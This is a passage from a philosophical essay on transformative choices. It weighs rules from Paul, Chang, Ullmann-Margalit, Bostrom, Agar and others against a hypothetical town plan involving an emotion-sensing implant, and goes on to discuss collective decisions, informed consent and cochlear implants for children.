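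Chang's account applies when the existing reasons don't settle what to do. Suppose a woman knows a lot about nursing and teaching, and has weighed the pay, hours and usefulness of each without finding that either is better. Chang thinks the woman can put her will behind nursing, and that this commitment strengthens her reasons for it and makes her the kind of person for whom nursing is the rational choice. Some philosophers, such as Christine Korsgaard, go further and hold that the will can create reasons from nothing.

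Chang allows commitment to count only when other reasons leave the matter open, so nobody can make a clearly worse option rational by committing to it. Many philosophers still doubt that the will can add to a person's reasons at all, and Chang's method depends on the claim that it can.

Even if Chang is right about the will, a reviewer considering the implant faces a difficulty that the nurse doesn't. The nurse knows her reasons, and they don't decide the matter. The reasons for and against the implant may be decisive, but nobody knows what they are. If residents committed themselves now, they might be choosing something that a few months' experience would show to be plainly worse.

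Commitment can decide more cases when the figures are usable but rough. In Pettigrew's sum, the new life scores 62 − 32w, where w is the weight on present values, and the present life scores 50. A resident might reasonably treat any score for the new life between 45 and 55 as too close to 50 to decide between them. That range covers every w from about 0.22 to 0.53. A resident with a weight in that range could make the new life hers by committing to it, or commit to the old one.

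A reviewer who votes yes might commit herself to the town's future, but on Chang's account that would change only who the reviewer is. Each resident would still have to make her own commitment, and some would not. So commitment can't help decide on the plan until the evidence is exhausted, and after that it permits either answer.

### Smaller steps and a way back

Ullmann-Margalit denied that people can optimise when they make big decisions, because the values they would use to find the best option are themselves at stake. In 1977 she and Sidney Morgenbesser had argued that even in some large matters people pick without a reason to prefer one option, as they do between identical sweets. In her 2006 paper she wrote that people choose their most fundamental standards "in total freedom and without appeal to reasons".

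She thought some ways of making such a choice were more reasonable than others, even when a person can't choose rationally in the sense of optimising. Big decisions are hard partly because they break sharply with the life before and partly because they can't be undone, so it is reasonable to make them more gradual and easier to reverse. A couple thinking of marrying, for example, can live together first, which makes the change less abrupt and leaves them a way out.

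This advice doesn't require rating the new life, and it fits the town better than anything so far. The plan already includes a year in which residents can undo everything. A reviewer who follows Ullmann-Margalit would approve that year but reject ending the option to undo the changes afterward. She would also prefer introducing the changes one at a time.

However, people who go back may not recover all they gave up. Suppose the planner's figures are right and residents can switch off the implant and move out at any time. The 1,000 people living at 5 would leave. If their values had changed for good, they would rate the old life at 20, so each would gain 15 points by leaving. If their old values returned with the old life, they would be back at 50, a gain of 45 points. A resident therefore gains most by leaving early, before her values have changed much.

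Smaller steps are also risky, because a series of moderate changes can add up to a radical one even if no single change is regrettable. In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies imagines a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics. Political life slowly draws them apart until their marriage is a convenience that reassures voters. They look back on their early love as naive and have no regrets. Davies thinks that if they had foreseen this, they would have had strong reasons to resist it at the start.

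Suppose the planner introduces the new life in four stages. At each stage, a resident rates the next one 2 points above her current life by the values she has then, and she accepts all four. By her original values, she might still rate the final stage at 30 and the life she left at 50. The Stanford entry raises the question of whether each step towards a transformation could be rational when a single leap would not be. In this example, the answer depends on which values the resident uses when she looks back.

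Another reason to prefer gradual change, according to Davies, is that partners who change slowly can influence each other's development. They can do this only if they notice the changes, so residents would need to compare each stage with their original life as well as with the previous stage. But some changes, such as having a child, can't be made gradually in the way that a couple can live together before marrying.

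### Goods that may already be ours

Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, are more willing to proceed without an estimate. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) thinks people may understand the lives of greatly enhanced humans no better than apes understand human life. Human senses are only a few of those possible. Some animals have sonar or sense electricity, and Bostrom suggests that radio transmitters connected to the brain might one day give people a kind of telepathic sense, close to what the town's planner proposes.

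Bostrom thinks there is a serious possibility that some of the lives now out of reach for humans are extremely valuable, and that this possibility is itself a reason to develop the means to find out. For example, if Beethoven or Goethe had lived in good health until today, they might have become grumpy old men who talked only about their youth, or they might have reached a maturity that nobody can now imagine.

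A critic will ask why anyone should care about these lives now if only enhanced people would value them. Bostrom answers with a theory from David Lewis, whose work on experience Paul drew on. On Lewis's dispositional theory, something is a value for a person if and only if she would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking about it as clearly as possible.

Bostrom's argument relies on a theory that what a person values depends on how she is disposed to respond under ideal conditions, and she has those dispositions now. She may fall short of those conditions because she lacks the senses or intelligence to become acquainted with some good, so that good may already be among her values even if she doesn't want it and doesn't want to want it. On this theory, a resident who rates the new life at 30 could be wrong about her own values. Bostrom concludes that people can explore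 such goods without giving up what they value today.

The conclusion is only that these goods *may* be among our values, and the argument gives no probability that they are. The theory equally allows for terrible things that people can't yet grasp and would want to avoid if they understood them. So a reviewer who trusts no estimates can't treat her ignorance as proof that the plan is bad, but the argument gives her no reason to think the implant is one of the goods.

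Paul's fourth premise also raises a problem for Lewis's test. The resident would have to become acquainted with life with the implant and then say what she would want to want. But if she becomes acquainted by living with it, and doing so also changes her core preferences, she will answer from her later values, not the current ones the test was supposed to reveal. To avoid this, the test would have to give her perfect acquaintance while leaving her values otherwise unchanged, which may be impossible in a transformative case.

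Bostrom's practical advice is more cautious than his picture of the future. He writes that people may not learn which parts of themselves they would give up until they know the options better, and that they may need to explore those options carefully and incrementally to find out. He thinks adding abilities threatens a person's identity less than taking them away, as long as her important memories, activities and feelings survive. He also wants the technology to be available to everyone who wishes to use it. Applied to the town, his argument supports letting volunteers try the implant, but not giving it to people who would rather not have it.

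### Agar's case against replacing one's standards

The philosopher Nicholas Agar makes the main opposing case in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). He accepts moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to what people can now achieve, such as a genetic change that let someone run like today's elite athletes. He rejects radical enhancement, which takes abilities far beyond that, such as an intellect far greater than Einstein's. An implant that let people sense emotions directly would probably be radical.

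His objection concerns what he calls transformative change. As Blackford quotes the definition, this is a change to someone's mental or physical characteristics that "warrants" a significant change in how she evaluates her experiences, beliefs or achievements. Because the new evaluations are warranted, they need not be errors. Things she was right to treasure before the change may really be worth much less to her afterward.

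Agar illustrates this with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over sleeping people. The victims keep their memories but lose love, ambition and the other human emotions. They are pleased to have lost these emotions, cooperate much better than before and try to convert everyone else. Agar doesn't think being one of these "pod people" is objectively bad. But he thinks it would be imprudent for a human being to become one, even if she knew she would be glad afterwards, because a prudent person should judge the choice by the standards she has when she makes it.

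He gives several examples of what people would lose. Some goods, such as prize money, are external to an activity, while others are part of it. The chess computer Deep Blue could evaluate 200 million positions a second. A player with that ability on a chip in her brain could win more prizes, but she would miss what Garry Kasparov gained by developing his talent over many years. Love could also suffer if one partner became vastly more intelligent. Their shared pastimes would bore her, and the relationship might come to resemble one between an adult and a child. If both partners changed, their interests might diverge.

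Agar also fears that enhancement would never end. Children outgrow their interests, but most become adults with fairly stable ones. A person with a reason to enhance her mind once would have the same reason to do it again, so her interests might never settle.

Davies compares the argument with G. A. Cohen's defence of conservatism about value. Cohen thought people have a reason to keep a beautiful statue even if destroying it would make room for a better one. Davies finds this most convincing for relationships, since nobody who takes a friendship seriously drops it as soon as she meets more impressive people.

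For the town, Agar's argument counts against the implant but has little bearing on the rest of the plan, since people have long worked shorter weeks and shared houses. The fall from 50 to 20 in residents' rating of their old lives is the kind of loss he has in mind.

### What the replies leave of it

A review of Agar's 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that many people have feared a change for the reasons Agar gives and been wrong. Americans in the 1950s thought communists had been brainwashed by an alien ideology, Romans may have thought much the same of early Christians, and white southerners saw racial integration as a threat to their fundamental values. The review also imagines an eighteenth-century predecessor of Agar who foresaw modern computers and could have condemned them for spoiling the value of mathematical genius.

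Agar could answer that these changes left people with human values, and that he objects only to going beyond them. Davies thinks Agar doesn't need this restriction. A young radical who dreads becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father has a reason to resist the change, although capitalists are entirely human. For Davies, what matters is how important a value is to its holder. Dropping the restriction makes the argument simpler and more plausible, but it also leaves the argument open to the historical examples. If a value's importance to its holder gives her a prudential reason to protect it, a segregationist has such a reason too. Moral reasons can defeat his, but the argument from prudence doesn't show that his values are the ones to give up.

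Davies also thinks Agar's predictions are too gloomy. Two music lovers who became far more intelligent might lose interest in Bach, but they would probably both still love music, and clever people enjoy plenty of simple things. He compares endless enhancement to walking along an infinitely long beach that gets slightly better the further one goes. A person who always goes on to the next stretch will never sit down and enjoy the sea. Most people would stop somewhere, and they could also stop enhancing themselves.

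He also argues that a preference for existing values is only one reason among others, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Agar objects only to radical enhancements, which are the ones most likely to bring large benefits. Some people would also lose less than others. Someone who dislikes the person she is, or who doesn't define herself by her relationships, might welcome a change that would horrify others.

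Blackford replies that Agar's conclusion would follow easily if people's current values included a wish that those values never change, but most people have no such wish. When they train for a profession or start a family, they show that they are open to some change in what they care about. Judging by present values therefore doesn't commit anyone to keeping them. Blackford admits that this doesn't fully solve the problem for radical enhancement, because someone who is open to becoming a doctor isn't necessarily open to every other kind of change.

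Davies's version of Agar's argument seems to be the strongest surviving one. It gives a reason that benefits can outweigh, so weighing it requires an estimate of the benefits. A reviewer who trusts no estimate can still use the reason to decide where the burden of proof lies. She would keep what residents now treasure until someone produced evidence good enough to justify losing it.

The two sides disagree more about the final goal than about what to do next. Bostrom recommends careful exploration. Agar, according to Davies, speaks somewhat approvingly of gradual movement towards radical enhancement, provided that people can still relate to their former selves, their children and their fellow citizens. Blackford, who is sympathetic to radical enhancement, wants to reach it through moderate steps, with a chance to take stock after each one. All three would object to a plan that gave the implant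 to a whole town and ended the option to withdraw after a year.

### Refusing because of the worst case

A reviewer who trusts no probabilities could still apply maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The town's worst forecast outcome is a life at 5, below the present 50, so she would refuse.

She would refuse just as firmly if only one resident ended up at 5 and the other 9,999 at 100, so she can ignore every dispute about the planner's percentages. That is attractive when a mistake would be permanent. Blackford recommends something related for radical enhancement. He thinks there is little to say beyond minimising how awful the worst result could be by our present values.

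But nearly every important change has some chance of going badly. Suppose a woman has twenty opportunities in her life to change something important. Each has a 95% chance of leaving her with a life she rates at 70 and a 5% chance of leaving her at 40, while refusing would keep her at 50. Each is worth 68.5 in expectation, and on average 19 of the 20 would turn out well, but under maximin she refuses them all because each could leave her at 40.

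The rule would also rule out parenthood, since about 7% of parents in the German household panel had a lasting fall in life satisfaction. Limiting the rule to irreversible decisions does not help, because having a child is irreversible. Societies that followed the rule would have the same problem. Blackford notes that if earlier generations had been able to foresee the future, they might have blocked changes that people now welcome, such as the decline of many sexual taboos and of old justifications for war.

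The rule also treats the present life as safe, but the 50 is an average, and some residents are probably miserable already. If a few of them now live at 3, the worst outcome of refusing is 3 and the worst outcome of the plan is 5, so maximin favours the plan. A few unhappy people, whom the plan might not even help, would have changed the reviewer's vote. She also can't use the rule without trusting the 5 and the 50 and assuming that nobody has overlooked a worse outcome.

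Maximin is more useful for comparing versions of a plan than for deciding whether to change anything. If two versions differ only in that one lets residents have the implant removed at any time, the worst outcome of that version is probably less bad, and a reviewer can see this without exact ratings.

| Rule | What it requires | Verdict on the town | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revelation (Paul) | A wish to discover what the new life is like and who one will become | Curious residents accept and others refuse, so there is no single verdict | It can't rank two new lives, and it neglects the other people affected |
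| Aspiration (Callard) | A partial grasp of the good one is working towards | Shared households for those who want them, with a way out, but not yet the implant | Nobody has lived with the implant, and the good may turn out to be an illusion |
| Commitment (Chang) | Known reasons that leave the matter open | Either answer, separately for each resident, once the evidence is in | Not knowing the reasons differs from having run out of them |
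| Smaller steps and a way back (Ullmann-Margalit) | A change that people can divide up and undo | Approve the first year, but refuse to close the exit | Small steps can add up to a loss that people would have resisted at the start |
| Exploration (Bostrom) | The possibility that unknown goods are already among one's values | Let volunteers try the implant cautiously | The possibility comes with no probability, and unknown evils are possible too |
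| Keeping one's standards (Agar) | Present standards that the change would replace | Reject the implant, but not the shorter week or shared households | People have resisted good changes for the same reason |
| Worst case (maximin) | A trusted value for the worst outcome on each side | Refuse, because 5 is below 50 | It rules out most changes that people are later glad of |

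## Deciding for other people

Most of those rules are for a person making choices about her own life. A reviewer votes on the lives of 10,000 people, and she is at most one of them. Paul wrote mainly about people choosing for themselves, so the problem she raised may be smaller when someone chooses for a population.

### The case for statistics

Paul's objection to deciding by statistics depends on whose future is at stake. In *Becoming a Vampire* she finds impersonal facts an unsatisfying basis for choosing because the choice is about the person's own future. Paul and Quiggin's *Real World Problems* (2018) is also about reasoning from the first-person point of view.

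In her talk for Edge, Paul said that someone like Anne, who has a child only because the data favour it, undergoes a kind of self-alienation. A health minister who uses averages to decide which treatments to fund is not alienated from herself in this way. She would be doing her job badly if she ignored the averages and asked how she would like each treatment. So Paul's objection has little force against someone who decides for others, and the reviewer can treat statistics as the right kind of evidence.

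Crowds are also easier to predict than individuals. If each resident independently has a 10% chance of ending up at 5, there is about a 95% chance that between 940 and 1,060 of them will. The reviewer can therefore predict the number closely, even though a resident can't tell whether she will be one of them. But the prediction depends on the 10% being right. If the true figure is 25%, about 2,500 people will end up at 5, and the town's size doesn't reduce the error because the same mistake applies to every resident.

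Experimenters turn to groups for a similar reason. In *Transformative Treatments*, Paul and Healy (2018) explain that nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment, so researchers compare groups and report the average effect. But a treatment can change individuals a lot without changing the average. Suppose half the people in each group rate their lives at 30 and half at 70. The average effect is zero, but the treatment may have done nothing, or it may have moved everyone who would have been at 30 to 70 and everyone who would have been at 70 to 30.

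Paul and Healy are more concerned with treatments that change what people want. In their imaginary trial, psychologists divide undergraduates at random and a vampire bites half of them. Few of the students wanted to be vampires beforehand. Afterwards, all the bitten students say their lives are richer and they don't want to go back, while the others feel as they did before. The data can't show whether the bite revealed a preference the students already had or gave them new ones. Paul and Healy compare the second possibility to a trial in which an assistant pushes the subjects out through a side door and brings in different people to answer the final questionnaire.

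So acting for a population, like having a perfect forecast, helps with Paul's third premise much more than with her fourth. A good trial of the implant could establish that ratings of the new life rise from 30 to 62. But a reviewer who cared only about the final ratings would also have to approve of the side door if the new people were more cheerful.

### Reviewers who will live there

If the reviewers come from the town, they are partly choosing for themselves. The political philosophy blog post *Can We Make Rational Decisions to Transition to Justice?* suggests that citizens who move from autocracy to democracy have a transformative experience in their public lives, much as new parents do in their private lives.

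Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, argue that groups can have transformative experiences too. A group may not be conscious, but it can have beliefs and preferences, either because it formally endorses them or because its actions make sense only if it has them. Flatmates who adopt a new chore system, a company that hires someone, or a country that opens its borders may come to want things that the members did not foresee. On this view, the town as a whole would face a version of Paul's problem.

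A resident on the panel has a personal stake, but it is a small part of what she is deciding. If she rejects the plan because she would hate the implant, she is judging for 9,999 others by her own case. More seriously, residents who judge the result will have changed along with everyone else. Ten years later, the town's council would be made up of people with different values, who might not recognise a loss that would be obvious to the present council. An outside panel could still compare the town with its neighbours, but there would be no outside panel if a plan covered the whole world.

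### Adding up 10,000 verdicts

Residents rate their lives at 50 today. Under the plan, 6,000 of them would gain 30 points each, 3,000 would lose 5, and 1,000 would lose 45. The gains total 180,000 points and the losses 60,000, so the average rises by 12. A reviewer who goes by the average should approve the plan. She should also approve it if she counts each point lost twice as heavily as each point gained, but reject it if she counts losses more than three times as heavily. She can't work out the right ratio from the average alone. Going by the average, she would also rank this plan above one that would bring every resident to 60, although that plan would leave nobody worse off.

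The result of a majority vote depends on what residents think they are voting about, even though voting seems less dependent on the reviewer's opinions. The table assumes that all residents share the average present ratings and, as supposed earlier, that other people's moods already exhaust 2,000 of them.

| What each resident compares | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Her present ratings of the two lives | 0 | 10,000 |
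| The forecast average of 62 with her present 50 | 10,000 | 0 |
| The forecast for people like her with her present 50 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Her own later rating of the new life with her present 50 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Her own later ratings of both lives | 9,000 | 1,000 |

The town could hold only the first three votes before the change. The last two differ because of the 3,000 people who would fall to 45 and still say they preferred the new life. All five are majority votes on the same forecast, but their results range from unanimous refusal to unanimous approval.

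A majority can also approve a plan that makes the town worse off on average. If the 6,000 rose to 51 instead of 80, they would still outvote the rest, but the average rating would fall to 44.6.

Requiring unanimity would protect the 1,000 who do worst if they knew who they were. Before the change they don't, and if everyone trusted the forecast average, the 1,000 would vote for the plan too. Once people can tell that the plan is bad for them, a single resident can block it, and the rule gives no weight to the 6,000 who would have reached 80. The unanimity rule also favours the present arrangements, which never needed everyone's agreement.

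Before counting votes, the town has to decide whose preferences matter. Sebo and Paul discuss this question for effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reason to do the most good. One option is to judge each choice only by the preferences it would produce. They describe someone who would prefer law if she became an academic, finance if she became a lawyer, and academia if she became a banker, so whichever career she chose, she would prefer another. A town choosing among three ways of life could face the same problem.

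A wider rule would consider all the preferences people might come to have under any option, and perhaps those of outsiders and later generations. This avoids the circularity but makes the decision much harder. The town would also have to decide whose preferences count. If it used its present values to do so, it would tend to listen to people who already agree with it, but it has no other obvious standard. Sebo and Paul think people who value impartiality have some reason to prefer the wider rules, but they don't claim to settle the matter. Evidence about which decision procedure works best is also hard to get when the choice is transformative.

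### Letting each resident choose

Instead of combining verdicts, the reviewer could approve the plan only for the residents who want it. This might seem better because it would respect the differences between residents and fit the advice of most philosophers who discuss radical change.

Its main weakness is that people can use only what they know to decide whether to join. If residents know nothing that distinguishes them from one another, each has the same 60% chance of reaching 80 and 10% chance of ending up at 5. Those who trust the forecast will join, and the 1,000 bad outcomes will happen just as they would under compulsion. Those who trust their present rating of 30 will stay out, including people who would have flourished.

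Partial knowledge helps. Suppose the 2,000 easily exhausted residents stay out and the other 8,000 join. Then 5,400 people reach 80, 2,400 fall to 45 and 200 fall to 5, while those who stayed out remain at 50. The average is 64.1, slightly better than under the compulsory plan, and the number of people at 5 drops from 1,000 to 200. But 600 of those who stayed out would have reached 80 if they had joined, and 2,600 volunteers are worse off than before, though none of them could have known this in advance.

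The figures hold only if refusing leaves a person's life as it was, which is unlikely. Neighbours with implants could sense the feelings of a resident who has none, so she would lose some privacy without agreeing to it. Her friends might stop saying how they feel because they expect other people to know. Shared childcare would be hard to avoid if the nursery had closed. If life for the 2,000 who refused fell to 40, the town's average would be about 62, and almost all the benefit of letting people choose would be gone. If it fell below 39.5, the average forecast for easily exhausted people who join, such a resident could expect to do better by joining, even though she had good reason to avoid that life and nobody would be forcing her to accept it.

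A shorter working week is even harder to offer person by person, because much of its value comes from everyone having the same day off. The town would have to decide on the shared day off together.

A trial period would tell each volunteer more, but it has a problem that Sebo and Paul find in what John Stuart Mill called experiments in living. Someone considering a career in finance can take a summer internship, but one immersive enough to show her what the career is like may already be changing her. A week with the implant could be too short to learn from, and a year might change the person who has to decide whether to continue.

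Volunteers' experience is also weak evidence about people who refuse. Medical researchers sometimes ask patients which treatment they prefer, then draw lots to decide whether each patient gets her choice or enters an ordinary randomised trial. The town could use this design to compare people who wanted the implant with people who were willing to try it but would not have chosen it. Like Levitt's coin tosses, it would still leave out residents who refused to take part.

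### Consent to something one cannot imagine

Medical ethics usually requires patients to have relevant beliefs about a treatment's consequences before they can give informed consent. Villiger describes a dispute over whether anybody can meet that condition for psychedelic-assisted therapy, in which a patient takes a drug such as psilocybin as part of psychological treatment. Patients find the experience very hard to describe, and it can alter their values and personality.

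Jacobs, and separately Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon, are sceptical that patients can consent. Smith and Sisti think they can if doctors use an enhanced consent process, and point out that few people question consent to psychotherapy, which can also change who a person is. Villiger doubts the comparison because psychotherapy usually works slowly and psychedelics can work quickly. This difference seems important for the town. A resident who moves into a shared household can notice herself changing and leave after a month, but the implant may change her soon after it is switched on.

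Consent plausibly requires knowing about an experience, but not knowing what it is like. Before agreeing, a resident could learn the surgical risks, the forecast ratings and where they came from, how her values are likely to shift, and the last date on which she can withdraw. She could also learn that nobody can tell her what it is like to sense a neighbour's grief. If she then agrees, she is accepting a gamble whose possible outcomes she cannot imagine, but she does so knowingly.

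Paul sets a higher standard for authentic choice. According to Villiger, though, she accepts that science can replace imagination when it shows with very high accuracy whether an experience will be good or bad, so someone can authentically refuse heroin without having tried it. A forecast of 60, 30 and 10% is much less accurate than that, and a resident who relied on it would fall short of Paul's standard. Her consent could still be valid. Patients consent to chemotherapy on much less certain figures, and doctors don't first ask them whether they can imagine it.

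If ignorance of an experience invalidated consent, it should also make refusals uninformed. Villiger cites research showing that people with paraplegia, kidney failure and cancer consistently rate their well-being higher than healthy people do when asked to imagine having the condition. Some patients may therefore refuse a disabling operation because they overestimate how bad life would be afterwards. Yet hardly anyone thinks a surgeon may operate against their wishes for that reason. People have the authority to decide what happens to their bodies even when they judge badly.

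A resident's later approval can't supply consent she never gave, as Paul and Healy's vampires illustrate. Consent given beforehand has limits too. Some philosophers argue that an advance directive, which records a person's wishes for future medical care, may carry little moral weight once she has dementia, because she wrote it without knowing what the illness would be like or how it would change her preferences. A resident who signs up for the implant similarly doesn't know what living with it will be like in ten years or how it will have changed her preferences. This is a reason to let her withdraw at any time, so that her later self can give or refuse consent.

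The reviewer can't consent on anybody's behalf. Her job is closer to that of a hospital ethics committee, which allows doctors to offer an experimental treatment but leaves each patient to accept or decline it. She could approve offering the implant in this way. That approach won't work for the shorter week or the closing of the nursery, because those would affect people whether or not they agreed.

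### The duty not to interfere

The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi, quoted in the Stanford entry, defends a "moral duty not to interfere with the autonomous self-making of others" when they choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. This duty applies directly to the people who hold this power. It builds on Paul's account of revelation. If such a choice belongs to the person because it is a way of finding out who she will be, other people shouldn't make it for her.

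In the town, this counts against both imposing the implant and forbidding it. A resident who wakes up with a new sense because 6,000 people voted for it has been transformed without choosing to be. If 500 residents want to know what the implant is like and who they would become, a reviewer who refuses stops them because she disapproves of what they might turn into, or fears it on their behalf.

Akhlaghi's duty, as quoted, protects people who choose to change. Someone who decides to stay as she is also shapes who she becomes, so it would be strange to protect her less. But when people share an arrangement, the claims of those who want to change it conflict with the claims of those who want to keep it. If the town keeps its nursery, the residents who want communal childcare may not have enough families to make it work, and if the nursery closes, the other parents lose the life they chose. Either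 decision interferes with somebody, so the town can't use the duty to choose between them.

The duty is plausible only if it sometimes gives way to other considerations. Friends are surely entitled to try to stop someone from joining Ammann's coercive jazz cult. The strongest reason to limit the implant is its effect on neighbours who have not agreed to be sensed. If the technology permits it, a reviewer might allow volunteers to sense only one another. This would restrict them a little, but they could still find out who they become without involving anyone else.

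### Children who cannot choose

Young children can't volunteer, refuse or consent, so somebody has to decide for them. The real case closest to the town's is the cochlear implant. Paul's example in the Edge talk was a deaf adult who has built his life around the Deaf community and can't know what hearing would be like for him, but who can decide for himself. Parents who wait until a child born deaf is old enough to decide are also making a choice, and it may greatly reduce what he gains from an implant, because children learn to make sense of sound and speech most easily when they are very young. The Stanford entry says that children ideally receive the implant extremely early, usually before the age of three.

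An infant also has no settled core preferences for the operation to replace, unlike the other people in this story. He will develop values either way. The parents must decide which values to help form, and neither option leaves him as he is.

Many parents assume that hearing must be better. Disability advocates reply that being deaf is what Barnes calls a mere difference, rather than a bad one. On this view, deafness alone doesn't make a person worse off, although living in a society organised around hearing often does. Deaf and hearing communities each offer goods the other can't. If most deaf children receive implants and grow up speaking, fewer will sign, and a family that refuses will join a smaller signing community than it would have a generation earlier. People in the town who refuse would be in much the same position.

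Reports from adults who received implants as children can answer only part of the question. A woman who grew up with an implant can say how well she follows a conversation in a noisy room and whether she feels at home among hearing people, deaf people or neither. Neither she nor someone who grew up in a Deaf community without an implant can say what the other kind of life would have been like for them. Both are likely to be glad of the lives they have, as Harman's example of Stevie suggested. Complaints are more informative. If a fifth of adult recipients said they had stopped using the device, or wished their parents had also taught them to sign, gladness about their own lives couldn't explain those answers.

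The Stanford entry connects the case with Parfit's non-identity problem, which concerns choices that determine who will exist. Suppose a prospective parent chooses between two embryos and picks the one that will develop into a person with monthly migraines. She seems to have done something wrong, but it is hard to say whom she has harmed, because the person with migraines would not otherwise have existed and is glad to be alive. Similarly, a child who grows up with an implant may become so different from the person he would have been without it that wishing his parents had refused would be like wishing he had never existed. On that view, he has no complaint whichever choice his parents make.

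The comparison is imperfect because two embryos would become two people, while the deaf baby is ordinarily understood to be one person who will exist whatever his parents decide. If a surgeon damaged his sense of balance, he could complain about that however much the implant had shaped him. Taken strictly, the argument would also excuse the clown's father, whose son might say that he would have been an unrecognisably different person if his legs had been left alone.

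The entry also argues that even if the child would be the same person in both futures, someone raised in one can't put a subjective value on the other, so he can't easily claim that he would have been better off there. It takes this as evidence that standard decision procedures give little help even when people choose for others. This is a fair warning against adding up ratings from the two groups, but parents can still compare particular harms. A child who can't follow speech well and has never learned to sign would be badly off by the standards of both communities. Parents can guard against this by teaching him to sign whether or not he has an implant. Doing so doesn't settle whether to choose the operation, but it makes either choice safer and makes it easier for him to move between the two communities when he is older.

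Parents in the town would know less than parents of deaf children do, because they could not meet adults who had grown up sensing other people's emotions. Suppose the planner reports that the new implant, like the cochlear one, works best if surgeons fit it before the age of three. A rule that only adults may have it would protect children from a change they didn't choose, but those who wanted it later would get a poorer version of the sense. Because the reviewer can't ask anyone who grew up with the implant, she has good reason to accept that drawback for now. She would also have to ask what it is like for a four-year-old without the implant to live with parents who can always feel when he is afraid.
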